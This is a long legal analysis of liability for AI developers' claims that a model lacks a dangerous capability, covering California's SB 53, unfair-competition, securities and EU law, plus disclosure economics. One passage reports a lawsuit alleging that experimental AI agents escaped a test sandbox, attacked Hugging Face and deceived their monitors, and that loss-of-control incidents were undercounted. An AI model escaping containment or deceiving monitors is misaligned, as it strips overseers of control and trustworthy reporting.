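A developer that meets the good-faith exception in SB 53 may still be liable under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a business has a safe harbor from the UCL when another law actually permits its conduct, but not merely because that law doesn't forbid it. The SB 53 exception probably gives no safe harbor, because it only lifts SB 53's own bans and doesn't make the statement lawful for every purpose.

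The UCL allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication separately, so 400 violations could match SB 53's $1 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. An absence claim in a single card might count as one violation or many, depending on how the developer circulated it and how the court counts.

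Private parties can sue under the UCL if they lost money or property because of the practice, but they can obtain only restitution and court orders. They might also try to base a claim on a violation of SB 53, since the UCL lets plaintiffs treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice. The California Supreme Court allowed this in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) for a federal banking law that gave private parties no right to sue. Only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53, but that limit may not bar private plaintiffs from seeking an order to correct a false statement, since such an order is not a fine. Courts have not yet settled whether private plaintiffs can use SB 53 this way.

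At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims under section 5 of the FTC Act, whether or not the company intended to deceive. A business must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim at the time it makes the claim. In 2024 the agency accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias, and IntelliVision settled. Like a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, IntelliVision's claim was that something was absent, and the FTC could challenge the evidence without first proving that the software was biased. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for later breaches of an order. Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of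 Oversight*, reported in mid-November that Congress was still considering a comprehensive AI bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

### Securities law and Anthropic's share offering

Absence claims matter to investors because a developer whose model turns out to have crossed a threshold may have to delay a release, pay for more safeguards or, as OpenAI did with Astra, pause internal work.

Rule 10b-5, the main US federal rule against securities fraud, prohibits material misstatements in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to both listed companies and private companies that sell shares to investors. It can cover a system card if investors would reasonably rely on it, even if the company wrote it for a different audience. But plaintiffs must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, so a developer that made an honest mistake would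 normally win. Private plaintiffs must also prove reliance and a resulting loss. Saying nothing about a capability is even safer for the developer, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

Section 11 of the Securities Act is much stricter. It covers the registration statement, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before a public sale of shares. If that document contains a material error or omits a material fact that the company had to disclose when it takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue the company without showing that anyone was dishonest or careless. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the company's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors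 and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. The company can't use that defense, but it can defend itself by showing that the buyer already knew the truth, or that something else caused all or part of the fall in the share price.

Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and its registration statement includes a materially false absence claim. Someone then shows that the model has the capability, and the share price falls to $70. Investors who still hold their shares and sue while the price is $70 can claim $30 a share. If the company proves that $10 of the fall came from a general drop in AI stocks, it owes $20 a share, or $2 billion if every original buyer has a valid claim. It would owe this even if its testing had been excellent. The total is 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

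This became a practical matter on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed a registration statement (Form S-1) for its initial public offering. The company filed Amendment No. 2 on November 10, when the registration had not yet taken effect. Anthropic therefore could not yet complete sales of the registered shares, and nobody could have a section 11 claim over them. Liability would be based on the version in force when the registration took effect, not on earlier drafts.

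In 1995, Congress created a safe harbor that protects established public companies from private suits over their forecasts if meaningful warnings accompany the forecasts, or if the plaintiff can't show that the speaker actually knew they were false. The safe harbor does not apply to initial public offerings, so it would not protect a forecast in Anthropic's registration statement for such an offering that its next model was unlikely to reach some dangerous level. It also doesn't cover a claim that an existing model lacks a capability, because that is a claim about the present. Courts can still consider warnings under older case law, and they have special rules for statements of opinion.

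Section 11's strict rule, however, would apply to the claim about CB-2 only if Anthropic repeated it in its registration statement or formally made the system card part of that document. Posting the card on its website doesn't make it part of the statement. A company selling shares can leave such claims out of the statement, as long as the omission doesn't make the rest misleading or break a disclosure rule. The card itself would still be subject to Rule 10b-5, which requires much greater fault for liability.

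### The EU AI Act

The European Union's rules apply to information that companies give regulators, even if it never becomes public. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for documents and information about it, and can fine the provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It can do so only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that was careful but wrong should have a defence. An answer that left out an alarming test result would count as incomplete.

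The Commission's power to impose these fines began on August 2, 2026. Its November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act did not change that date. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. For a provider with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Under a separate provision, misleading answers to national authorities can lead to fines of up to €7.5 million or, for larger companies, 1% of turnover.

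A false absence claim in a public system card would not by itself break the rule on answers to the Commission, but it could matter if the developer sent the Commission the same card in reply to a request. It could also matter if the underlying assessment fell short of the Act's separate duties to evaluate the most capable models and reduce their risks.

### The disputes so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an absence claim about a frontier model was false. SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year. The most closely related lawsuits are at an early stage and mostly concern safeguards or general assurances of safety.

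An absence claim played an indirect part in the first public dispute over SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, so the group was not accusing it of denying that danger. OpenAI said the framework required the safeguards only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was clarifying ambiguous wording in the framework. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." The allegation was about compliance, but to decide whether the safeguards were required, a court might have to examine OpenAI's claim that the model could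 not work by itself for long periods.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe" while concealing serious risks. According to PPC Land (2026), the state brought ten counts, including deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and defective design, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation of its consumer law. The statements at issue include a promise to parents of "always-on teen safety protections" and assurances about ChatGPT's reliability. These statements describe how the product treats ordinary users, so Florida could prove them false by showing that ChatGPT often harmed or misled users, without showing that it had a hidden dangerous capability. The state also alleges that OpenAI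 cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to about a week to release it before a Google announcement. A developer that made an absence claim after such a shortened evaluation would find it harder to call the claim reasonable.

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL. The plaintiffs use the developers' statements as evidence that the technology is dangerous, rather than trying to show that those statements are lies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes executives' warnings of catastrophe, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly. The plaintiffs agree with the developers that the technology poses catastrophic risks, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." A developer that avoids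 false reassurance by stressing the danger can therefore give plaintiffs material for a different kind of case. To win, the plaintiffs still have to show that the developers' conduct was unlawful or unfair and that they themselves have standing to sue.

California's November 16 suit against OpenAI comes closest to testing a statement that something could not happen. In July, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated environments) strong enough to contain them. The state argues that OpenAI knew the models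 were dangerous and had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it does not accuse the company of hiding the models' skill at hacking.

An assurance that a sandbox will hold is much like an absence claim, because it means that no model in the sandbox can find a way out, and one escape proves it false. But the escape might show that the sandbox was weak, that the model was stronger than expected, or both. California also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. If California proves this, the court can find the assurances misleading without deciding how to treat a developer that had no warning.

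Later passages of the complaint also focus on safety promises. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint's caption cites the UCL and the state's public-nuisance law, not SB 53, although the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support its UCL claim. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with restitution, profits and court orders.

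California also objects to what OpenAI left out. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. An incomplete count could make a general assurance misleading even if each published incident report was accurate. The state will need internal records to prove what OpenAI knew when it gave its assurances. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that California complains OpenAI has so far answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

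## How do courts judge a claim that only later evidence contradicts?

Courts judge a statement by what was true and what the speaker knew when it was made, so a later event can't by itself make an honest report dishonest. California therefore needs OpenAI's internal messages.

Federal courts apply this rule most strictly in securities cases, where they do not let investors plead "fraud by hindsight", a phrase from *Denny v. Barber* (1978). In that case, a shareholder of Chase Manhattan's parent company pointed to bad news in the bank's later annual reports and alleged that earlier reports should have disclosed it. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the suit because the shareholder offered no facts showing that the managers knew of the trouble earlier or recklessly ignored it.

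In 1995, Congress tightened the rule by requiring investors to set out specific facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness, usually before they can demand any internal documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the US Supreme Court added that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. A developer accused over a claim that its model lacked a dangerous capability can nearly always offer an innocent explanation, namely that it tested the model and somebody later found a better method.

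### False from the start, though nobody knew

The rule against hindsight suits cases in which the facts changed after the statement. A loan that failed in 1976, for example, may have been sound in 1974. But a model's weights stay the same after release. If someone draws out a capability in March with tools that existed the previous September, the model had it in September too. An unqualified claim in September that the model lacked the capability was false when made, although nobody knew. The March demonstration is evidence of what the model could do in September, so the rule against hindsight doesn't exclude it.

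An honest developer can therefore use the rule to defend its state of mind, but not the truth of what it wrote. That defense is enough to defeat a claim under Rule 10b-5, but not one under California's Unfair Competition Law or section 11, where the company's fault doesn't matter. Some federal trial courts have narrowed section 11 liability for omissions by requiring that the omitted fact was known, or at least knowable, at the time of the offering. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a false statement.

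How much the March demonstration proves about the model in September depends on the method. If the demonstration used a prompt that anyone could have typed in September, it is close to conclusive. If it needed a tool invented in January, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable reader took the claim to cover future tools. If the attacker fine-tuned the model on thousands of worked examples, the developer can argue that the capability came from the examples and that the altered model is not the one it described.

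### When "we believe" can mislead

Developers often say they believe a model lacks a dangerous capability. The Supreme Court set the main rule for statements of belief in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued under section 11. An appeals court let the suit proceed because the opinion had been wrong. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves mistaken. It added that an opinion can still create liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it implies a basis that the speaker lacks.

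A developer might write, "we believe the model gives no meaningful uplift". To show that the developer didn't believe this, a claimant would need something like a message in which the people who approved the sentence agreed that the model plainly helped novices. A later trial that found large uplift would do little to show disbelief. Doubts among the testers would also do little, unless they reached the people who approved the sentence and changed their minds.

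The sentence by itself makes almost no other factual claims that could be false. But system cards usually also give reasons, and each reason can be challenged. If the developer added "because none of our expert testers obtained useful help", and one of them had, the statement would include a false factual claim even if the belief was sincere.

The greatest legal risk for an honest developer is that its claim implies a basis it doesn't have. The Court's example was a company that states "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. A reader of a system card would likewise assume that the developer had compared people with and without the model, or had a good substitute, and that the version it tested answered dangerous questions instead of refusing them. A developer might believe its claim and still mislead people if it had only given a multiple-choice quiz to a version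 that refused half the questions, or if it had overruled its own expert panel without saying so.

The Court did not require companies to disclose every fact that weighs against their claims. It thought a company would not mislead an investor by leaving out one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues had approved. By that reasoning, a developer could leave out a single biologist's dissent, though probably not if that biologist was the only one who had run the full test.

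*Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016) went further in the company's favour. Sanofi had expressed optimism about US approval of a multiple sclerosis drug without disclosing that regulators had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. The appeals court in New York found that Sanofi's statements were not misleading, partly because the investors were sophisticated and knew that regulators and drug companies argue about trial design. A court might not assume that an ordinary customer reading a claim about biological weapons knows as much.

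*Omnicare* was a section 11 case, but the federal appeals court that covers California applied it to Rule 10b-5 in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017). The court held that investors who attack an opinion as false must show both that the speaker did not believe it and that it was wrong. They can instead argue that the opinion misled them about its basis. Neither state AI law mentions opinions, but a judge deciding whether a developer's belief was "misleading" would probably start with *Omnicare*.

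### A denial without the studies to support it

*Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned a company's denial that Zicam, its zinc cold remedy applied inside the nose, could cause loss of smell. According to the investors' complaint, doctors and researchers had been telling Matrixx since 1999 about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. When the press reported in early 2004 that regulators were looking into such complaints, Matrixx called the allegations "completely unfounded and misleading" and said that no clinical trial of zinc nasal gels had produced any reports of lost smell.

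That second sentence was a scoped claim and may have been literally true. But the trials had tested whether zinc helped with colds, and Matrixx had not itself studied loss of smell. About two weeks after its denial, the company announced that a panel of scientists had found too little evidence to decide the matter.

The Supreme Court unanimously let the investors' suit proceed. Matrixx had argued that reports of harm can't be material until there are enough of them to be statistically significant, and the Court rejected any such fixed rule. It also found a strong inference that the company had been at least reckless, in part because Matrixx had implied that studies had ruled out the danger when none had examined it. In 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned people to stop using the nasal products. The justices mentioned the warning as an example of regulators acting without statistical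 proof, but they based their inference about state of mind on what the company allegedly knew in 2004.

Suppose outside researchers send an AI developer several accounts of its model giving real help with a pathogen, and the developer replies that no evaluation has found such help. If its evaluations never covered that kind of help, the reply is misleading in the same way as the Zicam statement, and nobody would have to prove that the model is dangerous. However, the Court did not hold that companies must disclose every adverse report, so a developer that received the same accounts and made no denial would be in a much better position.

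### Substantiation

The FTC can avoid most of the problem of hindsight by requiring a company to have adequate evidence for a claim when it makes the claim. The FTC adopted this approach, called substantiation, in *Pfizer* (1972), a case about a sunburn remedy. How much evidence a company needs depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. For claims about catastrophic weapons, the potential harm favors requiring strong evidence, but the cost factor favors requiring less, since a proper laboratory trial can take more than a year.

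A claim made without adequate evidence is deceptive even if it later turns out to be true. If the company had adequate evidence when it made the claim, later contrary evidence doesn't make the claim unsubstantiated, although the FTC can still argue separately that it was false. Once the company learns of the contrary evidence, it has to take that into account before repeating the claim.

The FTC is stricter when a company cites its evidence. Under its 1984 policy statement, a firm that says "tests prove" or "studies show" in an advertisement must have at least the level of proof it claims. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington largely upheld the agency's case against a pomegranate juice maker that had promoted small, favourable studies of heart health and left out a larger one that found no benefit.

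The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between its groups, but its interval ran up to a 2.6-fold increase in success. A developer could use the trial to substantiate "our trial found no significant difference", but not "our trial shows that the model gives no uplift", because the trial couldn't rule out an increase of that size.

Private plaintiffs in California can't win a false advertising suit just by showing that a company lacked evidence for its claim. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a case about homeopathic remedies, a state appeals court held that a private party suing over advertising has to prove the claim false, since the legislature gave only public officials the power to demand a company's evidence. A customer who sued over a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability would therefore have to demonstrate the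 capability, or at least show that the developer had misdescribed its tests.

The FTC has also given guidance on "free of" claims in its *Green Guides*, last revised in 2012. The guides cover environmental marketing, not AI models, but they show how a regulator can handle a claim of absence that nobody can verify down to zero. A company may call a product free of a substance that is present in a trace amount if the amount is no more than an acknowledged trace contaminant or background level, that amount doesn't cause the harm people associate with the substance, and nobody added the substance on purpose. In effect, the FTC reads "free of" as "below the level that matters". A developer could ask a court to read "no uplift" the same way, but it would first have to say what level of uplift matters.

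In 2012 the FTC also brought cases against Sherwin-Williams and PPG, which had sold paints as having zero volatile organic compounds. The agency alleged that this might be true of the uncoloured base but was often untrue after a shop added colour, and customers usually buy coloured paint. A claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability has the same weakness if it is based on the model alone but customers will use the model with search, code and laboratory software.

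### "Asbestos-free"

Johnson & Johnson's statements about its baby powder are probably the closest parallel in consumer product law to a claim that a model lacks a capability. The company said for decades that its talc, a soft mineral that can occur in the ground alongside asbestos, contained no asbestos. Like the claim about a model, this could be refuted by one reliable positive result but not proved by any number of negative ones.

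Much of the dispute was about what the tests could detect. In 1976 the cosmetics industry adopted a method that began with X-ray diffraction, which could detect the asbestos minerals of most concern only above about 0.5% by weight. A 400-gram bottle could have contained nearly two grams of asbestos and passed. Electron microscopes can detect far smaller amounts. In October 2019 a laboratory working for the FDA reported asbestos in one bottle at no more than 0.00002%, or 1/25,000 of the X-ray diffraction limit. Depending on the method, a report that tests had found no asbestos was consistent with a bottle containing none or a good deal of it.

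The FDA had been more careful with its own negative result. Its survey, completed in 2010, found no asbestos in 34 cosmetic products, but the agency warned that this did not prove talc products in general were free of asbestos, because it had tested few products and most talc suppliers had not sent samples.

Even the FDA's positive finding in 2019 did not settle whether the powder contained asbestos. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 33,000 bottles, then announced that 63 further tests, some on the bottle the FDA had tested, had found none. The FDA stood by its result. Each side had an explanation, since asbestos can be spread unevenly through powder and a laboratory can contaminate a sample. The company's experts have also argued in court that some of the particles other laboratories counted were ordinary mineral fragments, not asbestos. A developer could similarly dispute a demonstration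 of a dangerous capability by questioning whether the result is repeatable or meets the definition of that capability.

In *Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020), an injury suit by women with ovarian cancer and their families, the company's records mattered more than evidence discovered later. A Missouri appeals court upheld about $2.1 billion in damages, most of it punitive, citing evidence that the company had known of asbestos in its talc and had avoided more accurate ways of detecting it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in 2021.

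In *Hall v. Johnson & Johnson* (2019), a federal judge in New Jersey let most of a shareholders' fraud suit proceed. The shareholders alleged that the company had called its talc free of asbestos while holding test results that showed asbestos. In 2024 the company paid $700 million to settle claims by more than 40 state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the powder's safety. It admitted no wrongdoing and still denies that its talc contained asbestos or causes cancer. In March 2025 a bankruptcy judge rejected the company's third attempt to resolve the injury suits through a subsidiary's bankruptcy, and those suits returned to the ordinary courts.

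None of these outcomes establishes that a company is liable for calling a product asbestos-free after testing it honestly with the best available method. The evidence in *Ingham* was that the company had reason to know better. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be to learn that a stronger elicitation method exists but keep using a weaker one and reporting that it finds no dangerous capability.

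### Correcting and updating

A developer that learns of the capability after publishing its claim has to decide whether to disclose it. In securities law, a company has a duty to correct a statement that was false when made, even if it believed the statement at the time, and must do so within a reasonable time of finding out. A duty to update would apply where the statement was true when made but later events made it untrue. Courts generally accept the duty to correct but disagree about the duty to update. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the federal appeals court in Chicago recognised the duty to correct and rejected the duty to update. The federal appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia have accepted a duty to update in narrow circumstances, mainly where a company's earlier statement amounted to a continuing commitment.

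When a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, whether the duty to correct or the duty to update applies depends on which methods the claim covered. If the tools available when the claim was made were enough to draw out the capability, the developer has to correct the claim. If drawing it out required a method invented later, and the claim covered only existing methods, only the contested duty to update could apply.

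SB 53 does not expressly require developers to correct an old system card. But besides publishing assessments with each new model, a large developer must, according to the text on Public.Law, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A developer that knew an earlier claim was wrong could hardly repeat it in the next summary. Sending the old card to a new customer would also be a new statement, which a court would judge by what the developer knew by then. It is less clear whether merely leaving the card on a website counts as repeating the claim.

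### Reading "good faith and reasonable"

No court appears to have interpreted the good-faith exception in SB 53. The exception covers a statement that "was made" in good faith and "was reasonable", and the past tense suggests that a court should judge the statement by the circumstances on the day it was made. Good faith then means much the same as sincerity in *Omnicare*. To decide whether the statement was reasonable, a judge could borrow the FTC's factors or the section 11 defence for directors. Under that defence, directors are not liable for most of a registration statement if they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe it was true.

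Following industry practice would help a developer's defense but might not be enough to avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs had none at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If every AI company gave its testers only a few days, a court could still find that this was too little time to support a firm claim that a model lacked a dangerous capability.

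The exception also requires the statement itself to be reasonable, and reasonable tests don't guarantee that. After 300 failed attempts, it is reasonable to write "our testers did not succeed in 300 attempts", but it might not be reasonable to write "the model cannot do this".

### Anthropic's research speed, August to November 2026

A recent episode shows that these tests can be hard to apply even with the documents side by side. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold has two conditions. The company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, compared with the pace before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In August, Anthropic denied that AI had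 doubled its pace. That claim was about the company's research as a whole rather than one model, but it otherwise had the form of an absence claim.

Zinner compared the successive versions of Anthropic's share-offering document. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public August report with a private version that Anthropic had shared with the evaluator METR.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Wording |
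|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public *Risk Report* | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| October 26 | Form S-1 | Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it has occurred |
| November 2 | Amendment No. 1 | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had "in the past not identified" an acceleration until afterwards |
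| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | It was "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time" |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Amendment No. 2 | Anthropic had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on expected and not observed models and on its overall rate of progress |

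To prove the August sentence false, a claimant would have to show that AI had already doubled the pace by then. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which is less than 2, although METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold at that point.

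METR's separate finding that progress was about twice as fast by October is weak evidence about July, because the pace may have risen in between. The finding is also imprecise. Brinsa reports that METR's team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and that its main benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. Measurements this rough would make it hard for a claimant to prove that the August figure was above 2, or for Anthropic to prove that it was below.

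If a court treated the sentence as an opinion, it would look to the private version under *Omnicare*. That version helps Anthropic show that the opinion was sincere, because its central estimate was just under 2 and the company thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. But a claimant could use the same version to challenge the opinion's implied basis, arguing that readers took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean comfortably below 2, when the company privately thought a higher figure plausible. Anthropic could reply that it had warned readers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the public report as being "less confident in this assessment" than earlier ones, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A court would have to decide whether a general warning of lower confidence was enough when the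 company had a specific estimate so close to the threshold.

*Matrixx* is less useful to a claimant here, because Anthropic had studied the question and did not claim to have settled it. Whether its claim was substantiated is a closer question. Anthropic also wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". That seems to have been an accurate description of the indicators, but an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is weak support for a firm denial.

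Anthropic based the November determination on what it expected from future models, so the determination is not an admission that the August report was wrong. The duty to correct could apply if AI had already doubled the pace by mid-July, because the August denial would then have been false when made. If the doubling came in the autumn, only the duty to update could apply. The new filing does not establish which happened.

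Anthropic's denial that AI had doubled its pace might have been true in August while a denial that it had met the threshold was false, if it already expected a doubling. The policy's test is "observe or expect", and Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy took effect in July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also denied that its models met the threshold. A claimant would therefore want to know what Anthropic was forecasting in August and what time horizon "expect" covers. Zinner found that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company means or when it expects them.

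The changes between the filings matter under a different line of cases. In *In re Alphabet* (2021) and *In re Facebook* (2023), the federal appeals court covering California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that might happen when it already has. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook ruling, then dismissed the case in 2024 without deciding it. Anthropic's October filing warned that it might fail to notice an acceleration in time. A week later the company added that this had already happened, so the later filing no longer presents the failure as only a possibility.

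The November 2 version also still contained the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." That was true as long as Anthropic had made no designation, however fast research was actually moving. The nearby warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold made the sentence harder to misread. Anthropic removed the sentence eight days later, so it could matter under section 11 only if the final version restored it.

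An investor would also face the problem that faster research may raise a company's value. Someone who sold Anthropic shares in August because they believed the pace was slower than it was might have lost money, while a buyer might have gained. Regulators and the public had the strongest interest in an accurate figure.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General could argue that the denial was a misleading statement about how Anthropic had applied its framework. Whether Anthropic acted in good faith would depend largely on the private estimate and who had seen it. To argue that the denial was unreasonable, the state could point out that METR (2026) had already reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and in May expected an update to the public version, so the company had reason to word the August section carefully. Anthropic could point to the access it gave METR and to the number of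 informed researchers who still thought the denial was probably right.

Outsiders can't weigh most of this themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the withheld material includes forecasts for future models, which a court would need to decide what Anthropic expected in August.

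## What does disclosure theory say about good news that cannot be proved?

Economists study what readers infer when a company does not show its evidence. Their models assume hard evidence, which a company can show or withhold but cannot forge. The best-known result is unraveling, in which companies with provable good news disclose it, readers therefore take silence as bad news, and nearly every company ends up disclosing. This does not work for absence claims, because no developer can prove that its model is harmless. If readers assumed the worst about every developer that lacked proof, they would condemn harmless models along with dangerous ones.

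### Why sellers with good news reveal it

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains unraveling with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

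For example, five sellers might have goods worth $0, $25, $50, $75 and $100. If all five stay silent, buyers pay the average, $50, so the sellers of the $75 and $100 goods gain by proving their goods' value. Buyers then know that the three remaining goods are worth $25 on average, so the seller of the $50 good proves its value too. The last two goods are worth $12.50 on average, so the seller of the $25 good also discloses. Only the seller of the worthless good gains nothing from disclosing, and buyers can now infer from that seller's silence that the good is worthless.

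Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. As long as the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. Neither result depends on competition or reputation. Grossman's seller, for example, is a monopolist that the buyer will never deal with again.

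The argument does need several other assumptions:

- The seller knows the quality of its goods, and buyers know that it does.
- The seller can't lie, because buyers can check its claims or the law punishes fraud.
- Proving and checking a claim cost almost nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller wants to look good, and they draw the sceptical conclusion.
- Whatever the quality, the seller has evidence that proves it.

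Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping this assumption but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985) dropped it in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* to explain why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the firm's earnings. In Dye's model, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

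Suppose that firms are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that three-quarters of managers know their own firm's value. Managers who know it is above 33.3 disclose it, and those who know it is lower stay silent. Half of the silent firms have managers who don't know their firm's value, and these firms are worth 50 on average. The other half have managers who are hiding bad news, and these firms are worth 16.7 on average. Investors therefore value a silent firm at 33.3, so informed managers gain from silence only if their firm is worth less than that. If 96% of managers knew their firm's value, the cut-off would fall to 16.7. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms also withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information.

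In the same way, a developer with an alarming test result can, by staying silent, look like one that never ran the test. Google ruled out that second possibility for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it said that it had tested the model but not yet reported the results. Readers still could not tell whether the delay was due to bad results or slow paperwork.

### When can anyone certify a negative?

In Dye's model, firms with good news can still prove it. A developer whose good news is that its model lacks a capability cannot, so the last assumption on the list fails. A transcript of a successful test shows that a model has the capability, but records of failed attempts could also come from a capable model that was tested poorly. Unraveling never starts, because the developer with the safest model cannot show anything that the other developers couldn't also show.

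In *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, Bull and Watson (2004) define hard evidence as documents that exist in some states of the world but not in others. A debtor has a cancelled cheque only if she paid, so showing it is positive evidence that she paid, and failing to show it is negative evidence that she did not. A friend's testimony that she paid is weak evidence because she can get it whether or not she paid. The statement "we found no evidence of the capability" is nearly as weak, because a developer can truthfully make it if the model is harmless, if the tests missed the capability, or if nobody ran any tests.

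Their main theorem is about two parties who both know the true state and a court that orders one to pay the other according to the documents they show. A party can do better in state A than in state B only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- it has a document in A that it would not have in B;
- its opponent has a document in B that the opponent would not have in A.

If A is the absence of a capability and B is its presence, testing cannot produce the document that the first condition requires. Under the second condition, a court can still reward a developer for the capability's absence if an opponent would have proof of the capability whenever it existed, and would present it. The court can then treat the opponent's silence as proof that the capability is absent.

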